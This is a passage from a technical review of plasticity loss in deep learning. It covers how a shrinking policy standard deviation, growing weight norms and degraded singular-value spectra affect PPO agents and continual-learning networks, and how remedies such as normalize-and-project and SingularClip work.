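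How much this matters depends on the batch size. The actor for the simulated ant has 96,520 weights and biases and eight outputs, so a batch of 128 samples would limit the approximate rank to 1,024, about 1% of the maximum. The robot-arm actor has about 6,700 weights and biases and seven outputs. Its batches contain 24,576 samples, so the limit is 172,032, which is far more than the number of parameters and therefore doesn't restrict the rank. The experiments tested the predictions about gradients and sharpness but not the one about rank.

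### Resetting σ during training

To test those predictions, Grieco and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, to move its hand to a given position and orientation. Training lasted 5,000 iterations with 30 random seeds. Every 500 iterations they reset σ to its initial value of 1.0 and let it fall again. A reset changes σ abruptly but leaves the mean network's weights unchanged, so an immediate change in the gradient or sharpness is good evidence that σ caused it.

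Within each 500-iteration window, the researchers fitted power laws relating the gradient norm and sharpness to σ. Both rose strongly as σ fell, with average exponents of −1.24 for the gradient norm and −2.20 for sharpness, consistent with the predicted minimum magnitudes of 1 and 2. On logarithmic scales, the fits explained 64% of the variance in the gradient norm and 87% in sharpness.

Something other than σ also made the loss sharper throughout training, and resetting σ did not undo it. Between the first window and the last, the fitted gradient norm at σ = 1 doubled and the fitted sharpness at σ = 1 rose ninefold, about as much as it would from reducing σ to a third of its value.

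### Slippery Ant

These measurements concern gradients and curvature, which matter here only if they affect learning. The main evidence on whether they do comes from Slippery Ant, a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot must keep walking as the ground's friction changes. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the benchmark, and *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports results on the version that others now use for comparison. The agent sets the torques at eight joints. Every 2 million steps, the friction coefficient changes to a new random value between 0.02 and 2.00, and the agent has to adjust its gait.

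Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO learned well until the first change in friction and then did worse and worse. Changing two of Adam's settings, β₁ and β₂, made the failure less severe. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages change. The usual values are 0.9 and 0.999, so the numerator reacts much faster than the denominator. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger, Adam's steps grow to almost five times their normal size within ten updates. With both settings at 0.99, as in the tuned version, the steps shrink to about 0.6 times their normal size over the same ten updates. Dohare and colleagues found that the largest weight changes during training were much smaller with the tuned settings.

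Two further changes largely prevented the decline. The first was L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. The second was continual backpropagation, which reinitializes a small fraction of the least-used units throughout training. Dohare and colleagues combined it with a weaker L2 penalty on this task, and the combination performed better overall than L2 regularization alone. Used alone, L2 regularization needed a strong penalty, and they concluded that the resulting small weights kept the agent from committing to good behavior.

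Standard PPO also collapsed when friction was held constant. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then deteriorated, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, its feature rank had fallen and its weights had grown. These changes resembled the loss of plasticity that the researchers had seen in supervised learning. They attributed the decline to both forgetting and lost plasticity, because the agent lost a good policy and could not relearn it. They did not consider σ as an explanation.

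### Repeating the benchmark with σ under control

Grieco and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 seeds and recorded σ, averaged over the eight joints. Under standard PPO, σ collapsed along with reward. The two remedies that prevented the collapse in reward also kept σ higher. The higher σ may explain their success, but the dormant units and weight norms had also changed along with reward, so experiments that manipulate σ are more informative.

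In one experiment, the researchers recorded how σ changed in the agent with tuned Adam and L2, then imposed the same schedule on standard PPO. The second agent had neither the tuned optimizer nor the weight penalty, but its results were comparable. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and it shows that keeping σ high was enough to get the benefit of L2 on this benchmark without directly controlling the weights.

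In another experiment, they gave PPO the σ schedule of the collapsing agent and reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². Reward no longer collapsed, which fits the explanation that updates had become too large for the curvature. But it stagnated slightly above 2,000, while the successful methods reached about 4,000. Smaller steps evidently prevented the damage without restoring the ability to adapt. The narrow policy may not have tried the movements that the new friction required, or the agent may have learned too slowly to adapt in time, since multiplying the learning rate by σ² leaves only 1% of it when σ is 0.1. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

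The researchers also changed how they scored the agents. Dohare and colleagues had measured reward while the agents sampled random actions, which penalizes a large σ directly. The ant loses reward equal to half the sum of its squared torques at every step, so if the simulator does not clip the actions, noise alone lowers the reward by an average of 4σ² per step. With σ = 0.5, that is 1,000 points over a full episode, as much as the ant receives for staying upright. An agent can therefore score worse than another because it explores more, even if its mean actions are just as good.

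Grieco and colleagues removed this penalty by making each trained agent always take its mean action. The L2 agent and standard PPO with the matched σ schedule then performed equally well, while continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower, reversing the original ranking. This reversal calls for some caution because the two studies may have used different Adam settings. Dohare and colleagues set both β parameters to 0.99 in the tuned version, whereas Grieco and colleagues report 0.99 in their main text but 0.9 in their appendix. The result is still a good reason to evaluate agents both with and without sampling noise.

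### A robot arm with a locked joint

The final experiment tests whether raising σ helps an agent adapt to a new task. Grieco and colleagues took arm policies that had already learned to reach targets, locked the base joint, and trained them for another 500 iterations. One group began with σ reset to 1.0. The other three kept their existing σ and received an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Across 30 simulated seeds, the policies with σ reset learned much faster and solved the task within about 100 iterations. Stronger entropy bonuses also helped.

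They then ran one policy per method on a physical arm, choosing the seed with the median reward after 100 iterations. Each policy tried to reach the same 50 targets, and its score combined position and orientation errors, with a maximum of 0.1 for a perfect reach. The mean score was 0.045 after a σ reset, −0.009 with the strongest entropy bonus, and −0.013 with no bonus.

The paper reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁶ for these differences, based on variation between targets. They show that one particular policy was better than three others, but they are weak evidence of how much results would vary if someone trained the policies again. The 30 simulated seeds are better evidence of that, and the physical test mainly confirms that the advantage was not an artifact of the simulator.

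Resetting σ changed no weights in the network that computes the mean action, yet the agent then learned the new task quickly, so the network must still have been able to fit that task. An agent like this can look as if its network has lost plasticity when the actual problem is a policy too narrow to collect useful data, or too narrow for its step size.

### How strong the causal case is

Grieco and colleagues conclude that the benefits of the methods they examined are "fully explained by the standard deviation alone". For L2 on Slippery Ant, the matched schedule supports something close to this. The reverse experiment, giving the L2 agent the falling σ of standard PPO, is missing. If the agent then collapsed, L2's benefit would have come from its effect on σ. If it kept learning, smaller weights would also protect the agent, independently of σ. L2 could affect σ directly. If the penalty covers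 every trainable parameter and the agent stores ln σ as one of them, L2 pulls ln σ toward zero and σ toward 1.

*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that limiting the size of individual weights prevented PPO from collapsing on several simulated robots. Without clipping, the KL divergence between successive policies rose during training. Either a shrinking σ or larger changes in the mean would produce this rise, so σ and the mean need to be measured separately.

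McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained PPO for 400 million steps on a different implementation of Slippery Ant, where friction changed every 20 million steps. Standard PPO collapsed even with an entropy bonus. Using more data for each update only delayed its collapse. Their method periodically pulls each neuron's weights part of the way toward fresh random values, most strongly for neurons with small gradients. None of its 15 runs collapsed. McCutcheon and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not fully explain why partial resets work.

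The entropy bonus in those runs does not rule out a collapse of σ. With a coefficient of 0.001 and eight joints, the bonus raises the objective by 0.008 per unit increase in ln σ, however small σ has become. In the quadratic example with eight action dimensions, rescaled advantages and the mean at the best action, the reward term lowers the objective at a rate of 4 per unit increase in ln σ, which is 500 times as large. Real tasks are noisier, but the example shows that a small bonus can't guarantee a wide policy.

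Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They argue that networks lose plasticity when most directions in weight space lose their curvature, as measured by the Hessian. They kept agents learning on Slippery Ant by combining L2 regularization with a penalty for low feature rank. The rank penalty alone failed there and in all three of their supervised benchmarks. The two explanations are compatible on Slippery Ant, since a small σ can itself reduce the Hessian's approximate rank. But they found the same loss of curvature in image classifiers, which have no σ.

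A shrinking σ cannot explain every loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found widespread plasticity loss in agents trained on gridworlds, Montezuma's Revenge and ProcGen, a set of procedurally generated games. These agents choose among discrete actions, so their policies have no σ. For PPO with a Gaussian policy, however, a shrinking σ is a plausible cause of collapse and takes almost no compute to check. If σ is free to change during an experiment, researchers cannot safely attribute a remedy's success to healthier weights.

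## Tracking the growth of weight norms

Weight norms take little work to log because they depend only on the weights, not on the agent's states or actions. The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix W is

‖W‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ²).

A matrix with four times as many entries of the same typical size has twice the norm, so raw norms are hard to compare between layers. Dividing each layer's norm by its value at initialization gives a growth ratio that starts at 1 for every layer.

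The norm of the whole network is the square root of the sum of the squared layer norms, so the layer with the largest norm dominates it. If a network has a hidden layer with a norm of 30 and an output layer with a norm of 1, a tenfold increase in the output layer's norm raises the total by only about 5%, from 30.0 to 31.6. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* found that layers often grow at different rates, which makes learning harder because equal-sized updates to different layers then have unequal effects on the output.

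Instead of the Frobenius norm, some studies log the average absolute weight, which is much less sensitive to outliers. If one weight in a matrix of 10,000 weights grows from 0.01 to 1 while the others stay at 0.01, the Frobenius norm rises by 41% and the average absolute weight by 1%.

### Why norms tend to grow

An update U changes the squared norm of a layer to

‖W + U‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, U⟩ + ‖U‖²,

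where ⟨W, U⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term is always positive, so the norm falls only if the update points back toward zero strongly enough to outweigh it. An update at right angles to the weights always lengthens them.

If every update is perpendicular to the weights and has 0.1% of their initial norm, the squared norm grows linearly with the number of updates, and the norm grows roughly as the square root. The norm doubles after 3 million updates and triples after 8 million. Momentum speeds up this growth by adding part of each earlier update to the current one. An earlier update has already moved the weights in its own direction, so repeating it pushes them further outward. *HyperTransfer* (2026) cites work on the AdamP optimizer showing that momentum can cause excessive norm growth.

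Weight norms also grow more when the network is updated more often. In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) trained CrossQ, a relative of SAC that normalizes the critic's layers, and found that the critic's norms grew much faster with five updates per environment step than with one. None of this fully explains the growth seen in practice. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) calls it unclear why norms increase and lead to loss of plasticity, and suggests that training may be slowly diverging. A critic may also need larger weights to produce growing value estimates.

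### The effective learning rate in normalized layers

Many networks contain normalization layers. Layer normalization rescales a layer's outputs for each input to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and batch normalization does the same for each unit across a batch. If all the weights feeding into such a layer become c times larger, normalization divides the factor out again:

f(cW) = f(W) for any c > 0.

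Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives c∇f(cW) = ∇f(W), so

∇f(cW) = ∇f(W)/c.

Tripling the weights of a scale-invariant layer leaves its output unchanged but makes the gradient three times smaller. The gradient is also at right angles to the weights, because scaling the weights does not change the output. Plain gradient steps therefore always increase the weight norm unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks it.

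Only the direction of the weights affects the output, and a given update turns a long weight vector less than a short one. The effective learning rate is therefore the size of the update relative to the size of the weights. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a larger norm reduces the effective rate in two ways, by shrinking the gradient and by reducing how far a given update turns the weights. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the effective rate as η/‖W‖² for gradient descent and as η/‖W‖ for optimizers that divide out the size of the gradient, as Adam approximately does.

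The table shows what happens when a layer's norm grows from 10 to 30. Plain gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.01, and the Adam-like optimizer takes steps of a fixed size.

| Quantity | Norm of 10 | Norm of 30 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3 | 1 | 3 times |
| Update size, plain gradient descent | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 times |
| Update relative to weights, plain gradient descent | 0.3% | 0.033% | 9 times |
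| Update size, Adam-like | 0.03 | 0.03 | none |
| Update relative to weights, Adam-like | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 times |

A higher learning rate does not help for long, because it also makes the weights grow faster. In the earlier example with updates of 0.1% of the initial norm, doubling the update size doubles the effective learning rate at first. After 8 million updates, the effective learning rate is only about 4% higher than it would be without the doubling.

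Published definitions of the effective learning rate differ, which matters when comparing logs. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) defines it as the gradient norm divided by the weight norm. When the weight norm of a normalized layer triples, this ratio falls ninefold, even though relative updates under Adam fall only threefold. The ratio also falls when the gradient shrinks because the network has fitted its targets. Logging the norm of the actual update divided by the weight norm avoids both problems.

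Lee and colleagues tracked their ratio in the Simba architecture, trained with SAC on difficult locomotion tasks. In the critic, the ratio rose over time in the layers before the output stage and fell in the output stage. An average over the whole network could have looked steady despite these changes.

### Growth without normalization

In a network without normalization, larger weights usually make the output more sensitive to updates. In a network of four layers with rectified linear units and no biases, tripling the weights of one layer triples both the output and the output's gradient with respect to each of the other layers. Tripling the weights of all four layers makes the output 81 times larger and its gradient with respect to any one layer 27 times larger. An Adam step of the same size then changes the output 27 times as much, to first order. In a normalized layer, by contrast, tripling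 the weights reduces the effect of the same step to a third.

Lyle and colleagues trained a small image classifier to memorize random labels for a set of photographs, then replaced the labels and continued training, 500 times in all. Without normalization, the norms of the weights and gradients grew to unstable levels. With layer normalization, the weight norms still grew but the gradient norms shrank. Performance on later tasks fell in both cases.

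They then rescaled the normalized network's weights to their initial norm after each task, leaving their direction unchanged. Even after hundreds of tasks, the network performed as well as a newly initialized one. This is strong evidence that norm growth caused the decline in that network, because the rescaling did not alter its outputs. The task is artificial, though, and the test would be harder to interpret in a network without normalization, because rescaling would change its outputs.

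A network that can barely learn may still have a stable weight norm. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* trained several architectures on changing random labels for 15 million steps. In networks with normalization, performance fell smoothly as the norm grew. In networks without it, the norm rose quickly and then leveled off because saturated units no longer passed on the gradients that would have increased it further.

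This weakens Lyle and colleagues' (2023) argument that norm growth can't cause plasticity loss because its correlation with plasticity changes sign between settings. If norm growth damages a network and the damage then stops the growth, the final norm may not correlate consistently with plasticity. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) repeats this point and recommends tracking the distribution of how often each unit is active, which can reveal units that almost never fire and units that fire so often that they act as linear functions.

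### Normalize-and-project

Lyle and colleagues turned the rescaling experiment into a training method called normalize-and-project. It places a normalization layer before each nonlinearity and periodically rescales each weight matrix to its initial norm. The exact interval matters little, since rescaling after every step and after every 1,000 steps gave nearly identical results for Rainbow agents playing Atari games. Normalization layers often have trainable scales and offsets, which the method can rescale, pull toward their initial values or leave alone.

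The method can also separate norm growth from the learning rate. In one experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a normalized network on the same data, letting the weights of one grow and holding the norms of the other fixed. When they reduced the fixed-norm network's learning rate in each layer to match the other's effective learning rate, the two networks had identical training dynamics. A single adjustment for the whole network produced close but not identical dynamics.

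Holding the effective learning rate constant often made Rainbow worse, because the growing weight norm had been acting as a learning-rate schedule. The agent apparently needed smaller steps to learn finer details of the value function. With an explicit reduction in the learning rate from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, equivalent to a roughly 60-fold growth in the norm, normalize-and-project outperformed both standard Rainbow and Rainbow with layer normalization across 57 games. In a subset of the games, agents did best overall when the reduction finished halfway through training. Faster reductions sped up early progress but often led to an early plateau.

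The same decay can be harmful when the task changes. The researchers trained agents twice through the ten-game Atari sequence that Abbas and colleagues had used. On the second pass, standard Rainbow did poorly on every game, while the agent with normalize-and-project learned about as well as a newly initialized network. All the agents restarted their optimizer and learning-rate schedule at each change of game. This requires knowing when the task changes, and an agent outside a benchmark may not have that information.

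On a fixed task, a rising norm in a normalized network may usefully reduce the effective learning rate. It becomes a problem when the agent still has a lot to learn but its updates have become too small relative to its weights to learn it.

### Later methods that fix the norm

SimbaV2, Lee and colleagues' successor to Simba, rescales its weight vectors to a length of 1 after every update. Its average score on 57 continuous-control tasks was 0.892, compared with 0.780 for Simba. SimbaV2 also changed the critic's loss and reward scaling, so the improvement can't be attributed to the fixed norm alone. Periodically reinitializing the network helped Simba when it made many updates per environment step, but slightly harmed SimbaV2. Removing SimbaV2's learning-rate decay lowered its score to 0.863. That fits the Rainbow results, although the difference is small relative to the uncertainty.

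Palenicek and colleagues fixed the norms of the first two layers in CrossQ and applied weight decay to the output layer. Training became more stable, and the agent could benefit from five updates per environment step. On 25 tasks, it was competitive with BRO, which makes ten updates per step and periodically resets the whole network. They also lowered the learning rate tenfold and restored a slowly updated copy of the critic for computing targets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm either.

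More recent work extends the idea to the optimizer. *HyperTransfer* describes Hyperball (2026), which fixes the Frobenius norms of both the weight matrices and the updates, so their ratio changes only if someone changes it deliberately. In reinforcement learning, *Reward Inflation* (2026) lets the weights grow but gradually amplifies the gradients to keep the effective learning rate from falling. *SingularClip* (2026) lists a decaying effective learning rate as one of several mechanisms of plasticity loss. Fixing the norm may not prevent others, such as dormant units.

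### What weight growth predicted in PPO agents

Rescaling experiments show what norm growth can do. Juliani and Ash examined how well it predicts lost reward across many training runs. They trained PPO agents in small mazes where blue jewels earned a reward and red ones a penalty. Training lasted ten rounds, each long enough for the agent to converge in the first round, and the environment changed between rounds in one of three ways:

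- In the permute condition, the parts of the observation moved to new positions.
- In the window condition, 100 new mazes replaced the previous ones.
- In the expand condition, 100 new mazes joined the previous ones.

The researchers compared ordinary continued training with a full reset between rounds and with several remedies, using five random seeds for each. The remedies included penalties on the size of the weights or their distance from initialization, resets of the final layer or of dormant units, and shrink-and-perturb, which scales down all the weights and adds some newly sampled ones. For each method and condition, they compared the change in reward between the first and last rounds with several measurements of the network at the end.

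Larger weights and more dead units (units that never activate) both correlated significantly with lost reward, but gradient magnitude and the size of weight changes did not. In a regression on 27 data points that combined these four quantities with policy entropy, weight magnitude (p = 0.004) and gradient magnitude (p = 0.002) predicted the change in training reward. Dead units no longer did (p = 0.93), and entropy fell short of significance (p = 0.083).

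Juliani and Ash suggest that weight magnitude accounts for the predictive power of dead units. That is plausible, but 27 points are few for separating five related quantities, and the confidence interval for dead units included large effects in both directions. The result also did not carry over to mazes the agents had not trained on, where dead units were a significant predictor (p = 0.003) and weight magnitude was not (p = 0.15). The results table also gives p = 0.044 for the size of weight changes, although the text names only dead units.

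The analysis left out layer normalization, which directly affects weight magnitude. It also left out concatenated rectified linear units, an activation function that keeps both the positive and negative parts of each input and directly affects the number of dead units. But it included two other remedies, weight penalties and shrink-and-perturb, which also change weight magnitude directly. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect a difference between methods that shrink weights and methods that don't, and those that shrink weights may help for other reasons.

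Juliani and Ash say that their analysis does not establish causality. It compares quantities that changed together and does not vary the weight norm on its own. They suggest that trainability may depend on how far the weights have moved from their initial distribution, which the norm measures imperfectly. If training rotates a weight vector by 90 degrees without changing its norm, the vector has still moved 1.41 times its own length. Weights can also have a large norm without having moved, and enlarging the initial weights did no harm in experiments on the Metaworld robotics benchmark.

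### The same correlates in supervised learning

Supervised learning experiments exclude the effects of exploration, because the network's behavior does not affect its data. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* trained a network with three hidden layers on 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The network saw each version's 60,000 images once. Its accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. Meanwhile, its average absolute weight grew, the number of dead units rose and the effective rank of its features declined. At the largest step size, up to 25% of units were dead by the end.

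Weight growth began while accuracy was still improving, so it could have served as an early warning, but it gave no indication of when the decline would start. The remedies also affected the three measurements differently:

| Method | Weight growth | Other measurements | Loss of plasticity compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization | Stopped | More dead units and lower feature rank | Smaller |
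| Shrink-and-perturb | Stopped | Fewer dead units, but lower feature rank | Almost none |
| Continual backpropagation | Stopped | Almost no dead units and higher feature rank | None |
| Dropout | About the same | About the same | Larger |
| Adam | Continued | Poor on both | Much larger |

Every method that stopped the weights from growing reduced plasticity loss, which makes weight growth the most consistent of the three indicators here. L2 regularization reduced plasticity loss without eliminating it, even though the other two measurements got worse. Dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, increased plasticity loss without noticeably changing any of the three measurements.

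The standard network had no normalization layers, so the scaling argument above does not apply to it directly. The paper gives a related reason why large weights could slow learning under Adam. Each update changes a weight by at most a small multiple of the learning rate, so a unit with large incoming weights takes longer to change what it computes. Among units that contribute equally to the next layer, continual backpropagation therefore reinitializes those with the largest incoming weights first.

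## Measuring the rank of weight matrices

A weight norm gives the overall size of a matrix, but two matrices with the same norm can have very different effects on their inputs. Singular values describe this difference. For example, one matrix may stretch every input by about the same amount, while the other nearly erases all but one kind of input.

### Singular values

The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. These two inputs are perpendicular, and so are their outputs. Any other input is a mixture of the two, so the matrix stretches it by a factor between 1 and 3. The factors 3 and 1 are the matrix's singular values.

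Every matrix W has perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, … of length 1, such that

Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ,

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values. Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm. In the example, 3² + 1² = 10, and so does 2² + 1² + 1² + 2². The norm therefore gives the total, and measures of rank describe how the matrix divides it between directions. Multiplying a matrix by a constant changes its norm but not its rank by any of the measures below.

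### Five measures and what each one is for

- The algebraic rank is the number of singular values that are not zero.
- The stable rank is Σσᵢ²/σ₁².
- The effective rank is exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼσⱼ. This is the same calculation that converts a policy's entropy into a number of equally likely actions.
- The threshold rank is the smallest number of singular values that hold at least 1 − δ of their sum, often with δ = 0.01.
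- The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

These measures can disagree about a matrix with only four singular values:

| Measure | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 0.001) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 4 | 4 | Has the matrix lost a direction completely? |
| Stable rank | 1.19 | 3.00 | How strongly does the largest direction dominate? |
| Effective rank | 3.17 | 3.01 | How many directions have a substantial share? |
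| Threshold rank, δ = 0.01 | 4 | 3 | How many directions hold 99% of the total? |
| Condition number | 4 | 1,000 | How weak is the weakest direction relative to the strongest? |

The second matrix looks healthier by stable rank but much worse by condition number, and the two matrices have nearly the same effective rank. Algebraic rank is rarely informative because a trained matrix almost never has a singular value of exactly zero.

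Stable rank is the measure to log for exploding gradients, together with the Frobenius norm, because the two determine the largest singular value, σ₁. The condition number is more relevant if the concern is that errors no longer reach the earlier layers, but it depends only on the largest and smallest singular values. The spectrum (1, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) also has a condition number of 1,000, although it has three weak directions instead of one. Its effective rank is 1.02, so logging effective rank alongside the condition number reveals the difference.

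Stable rank can also be close to 1 when a matrix has many nonzero singular values. A matrix with one singular value of 30 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 1.11 and an effective rank of about 59. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) therefore favors effective rank, which better predicts how far one can compress a network. In a language model with 257 million parameters, a penalty on the singular values cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 while raising the validation loss by only 1.10%. A network can evidently lose more than half of its effective rank and still do its current task almost as well, but the experiment did not test how well it could then learn another task.

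Raw values are also hard to compare between layers. A newly initialized 256 × 256 matrix of independent Gaussian weights typically has a stable rank of about 64, an effective rank of about 206 and a condition number of around 1,000. A 784 × 256 matrix initialized the same way has a condition number of about 3.7. A condition number of 1,000 would be normal for the first matrix but alarming for the second, so it makes sense to compare each layer's values with that layer's values at initialization.

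Even a clear fall in the effective rank of a weight matrix may be harmless. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that effective rank falls during ordinary training in several architectures, as the largest singular values outgrow the rest. Stronger weight decay made it fall further. Yet penalties on large weights, such as weight decay, are among the more reliable remedies for loss of plasticity, which is evidence against treating a fall in effective rank as damage in itself.

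Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a library for studying plasticity, logs a "stable rank" that is actually the threshold rank with δ = 0.01. For the singular values (4, 1, 1, 1), it gives 4, while the standard stable rank is 1.19. *The Condition Number as a Scale-Invariant Proxy for Information Encoding* (2025) defines the condition number using the smallest nonzero singular value, rather than the smallest overall. By that definition, a matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 0) has a condition number of 1, the best possible, even though it has lost a direction.

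### Rank of what?

Papers often write "effective rank" without saying which matrix they mean. There are four common candidates.

Weight rank depends only on the weights. Feature rank describes a layer's outputs over a batch of states, in a matrix with one row per state and one column per unit. Yuan and colleagues' library applies both of its rank formulas to features. If every state in the batch is nearly the same, feature rank is low whatever the rank of the weights. Conversely, a weight matrix of rank 1 feeds the same signal to every unit, but rectified units with different biases switch on at different points and can produce features of full rank. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) found that Atari agents could learn successfully with low feature rank, although a sharp drop in feature rank usually accompanied a collapse.

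The third candidate is the change in the weights, either from one update or over a whole training run. A low-rank change can leave the weights with full rank. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning with a cap on the rank of the change. With a cap of 64, training worked and the change had an average effective rank of 13.8. Runs with caps of 128 and 256 collapsed, with effective ranks of 9.7 and 18.0, so no single cutoff on effective rank separates the successful run from both failures.

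The number of large singular values in a weight change also doesn't reliably indicate how many directions matter for performance. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that most of the improvement in a language model's reasoning came from the single largest direction of its weight change, although the effective rank of the change was substantial. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) found that networks that had learned algorithms also needed the smaller directions. Keeping only the 50 largest directions in each matrix of weight changes preserved about 88% of the squared norm, but accuracy stayed at chance.

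The fourth candidate is the rank of the Hessian, which counts the independent directions in weight space along which the loss has nonzero curvature. It depends on the weights, the data and the loss function, so it can change when a new task begins, before any weights are updated.

### How a weak direction blocks the error signal

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. This is the error signal that arrives from the later layers. Backpropagation multiplies it by the transposed weights and passes Wᵀg to the earlier layers. If

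g = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …,

then

Wᵀg = σ₁α₁v₁ + σ₂α₂v₂ + ….

Backpropagation through a weight matrix multiplies the error's component along each left singular vector uᵢ by the corresponding singular value. With singular values of (1, 1, 1, 0.001), an error along u₄ reaches the earlier layers at a thousandth of its strength. Two such layers in a row reduce it to a millionth if their weak directions line up.

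The weight gradient for the layer with the weak direction is gxᵀ, which does not contain W, so training can still strengthen that direction at full speed if the layer's inputs carry useful information. The earlier layers, however, barely change at first.

In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (August 2026) explain why this imbalance usually does no harm on a fixed task. Gradients tend to occupy a few directions, and the weights grow mainly along them. While the task stays the same, later errors mostly fall along these directions and pass through easily. After the task changes, errors may fall along directions that earlier training left weak.

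The argument is about plain gradients, and two common design choices weaken it. Adam rescales updates, which can restore a signal that has become uniformly weak. It helps less when an error has both strong and weak parts, because the strong parts dominate the update. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, also let some of the error bypass the block's weights.

### Condition numbers during training

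Kastner and colleagues trained a convolutional network to memorize random labels for 2,048 small photographs, assigning new labels for each task. The condition number grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last, and they report the same pattern for other architectures and tasks. In the first layer, the largest singular value only about tripled because weight decay limited the norm. Most of the imbalance came from a growing number of very small singular values, so it could easily have gone undetected in a log of the weight norm.

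To test whether the imbalance slows learning, they varied the initial weights of a network trained to fit a set of handwritten digits. They built each weight matrix from random perpendicular directions, with d equal singular values and the rest about 100,000 times smaller, then rescaled it to a fixed Frobenius norm. Across 20 runs per setting, the network needed more steps to reach perfect training accuracy when d was smaller.

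This is good evidence that the spectrum matters independently of the norm, but less clear evidence for the backward-pass explanation. A matrix with few strong directions also discards most of its input on the forward pass, so the network starts with much less information about each image. Fixing the norm also makes the remaining singular values larger, by a factor of eight when there are 4 strong directions instead of 256.

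The researchers also trained a network on a sequence of 35 random-label tasks using handwritten digits, in ten runs. A higher condition number at the start of a task correlated with lower average accuracy during it. Condition numbers tend to rise from task to task, but so do weight norms and other suspected causes of reduced trainability, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the experiment with altered weights.

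### How long recovery takes

A weak direction can grow back, and Kastner and colleagues derive a minimum time for this in a simplified network with two layers and no activation functions, whose output is W₂W₁x. Training is continuous-time gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The Frobenius norm of each weight matrix stays at 1, so norm growth cannot affect the result.

Let P be the projection onto some set of directions in the hidden layer. The quantity

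M = ‖PW₁‖² + ‖W₂P‖²

measures how strongly the two layers use those directions. Suppose the new task cannot be solved until M reaches some value m. The gradient of each layer along these directions is at most proportional to the strength of the other layer there, so if both start weak, both grow slowly at first. The proof turns this into the limit M(t) ≤ M(0)e^(4At), where A is √2 times the average length of an input. The time T to solve the task therefore satisfies

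T ≥ (1/4A) ln(m/M(0)).

If the task requires the weakest direction of both matrices, the bound grows as the logarithm of the smaller of their two condition numbers. Increasing a condition number from 10 to 1,000 raises its logarithm from 2.3 to 6.9, so a hundredfold increase only triples this term. If condition numbers grow exponentially during training, the minimum adaptation time grows linearly.

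The bound does not indicate how much longer learning might take. It also assumes that the new task needs the weak directions. A network with several strong hidden directions may be able to reuse them for the new task, since the error still passes through them at full strength. Whether real networks do this must be tested empirically. The theorem also does not cover networks with nonlinear activations, which determine which units pass on any gradient.

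### SingularClip

The proposed remedy limits both ends of the spectrum. Every K training steps, the algorithm does the following for each linear or convolutional layer:

1. It computes the singular values and directions of the weight matrix, after flattening convolutional weights into two dimensions.
2. It raises any singular value below 1/c to 1/c and lowers any above c to c.
3. It rebuilds the matrix with the new singular values and the old directions.

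With c = 2, the spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 1, 1, 1), and (1, 1, 1, 0.001) becomes (1, 1, 1, 0.5). Immediately after clipping, the condition number is at most c². Kastner and colleagues prove that no other matrix with singular values in the allowed range is closer to the original in Frobenius norm. But a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behavior. In the second example, clipping makes the layer 500 times more sensitive to inputs along the weak direction, which may carry only noise.

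On five sequences of image-classification tasks, SingularClip kept training accuracy higher than six alternatives did, including periodic resets and normalize-and-project. Each comparison had 30 runs. Resetting did worst where a single task was too short to learn from scratch.

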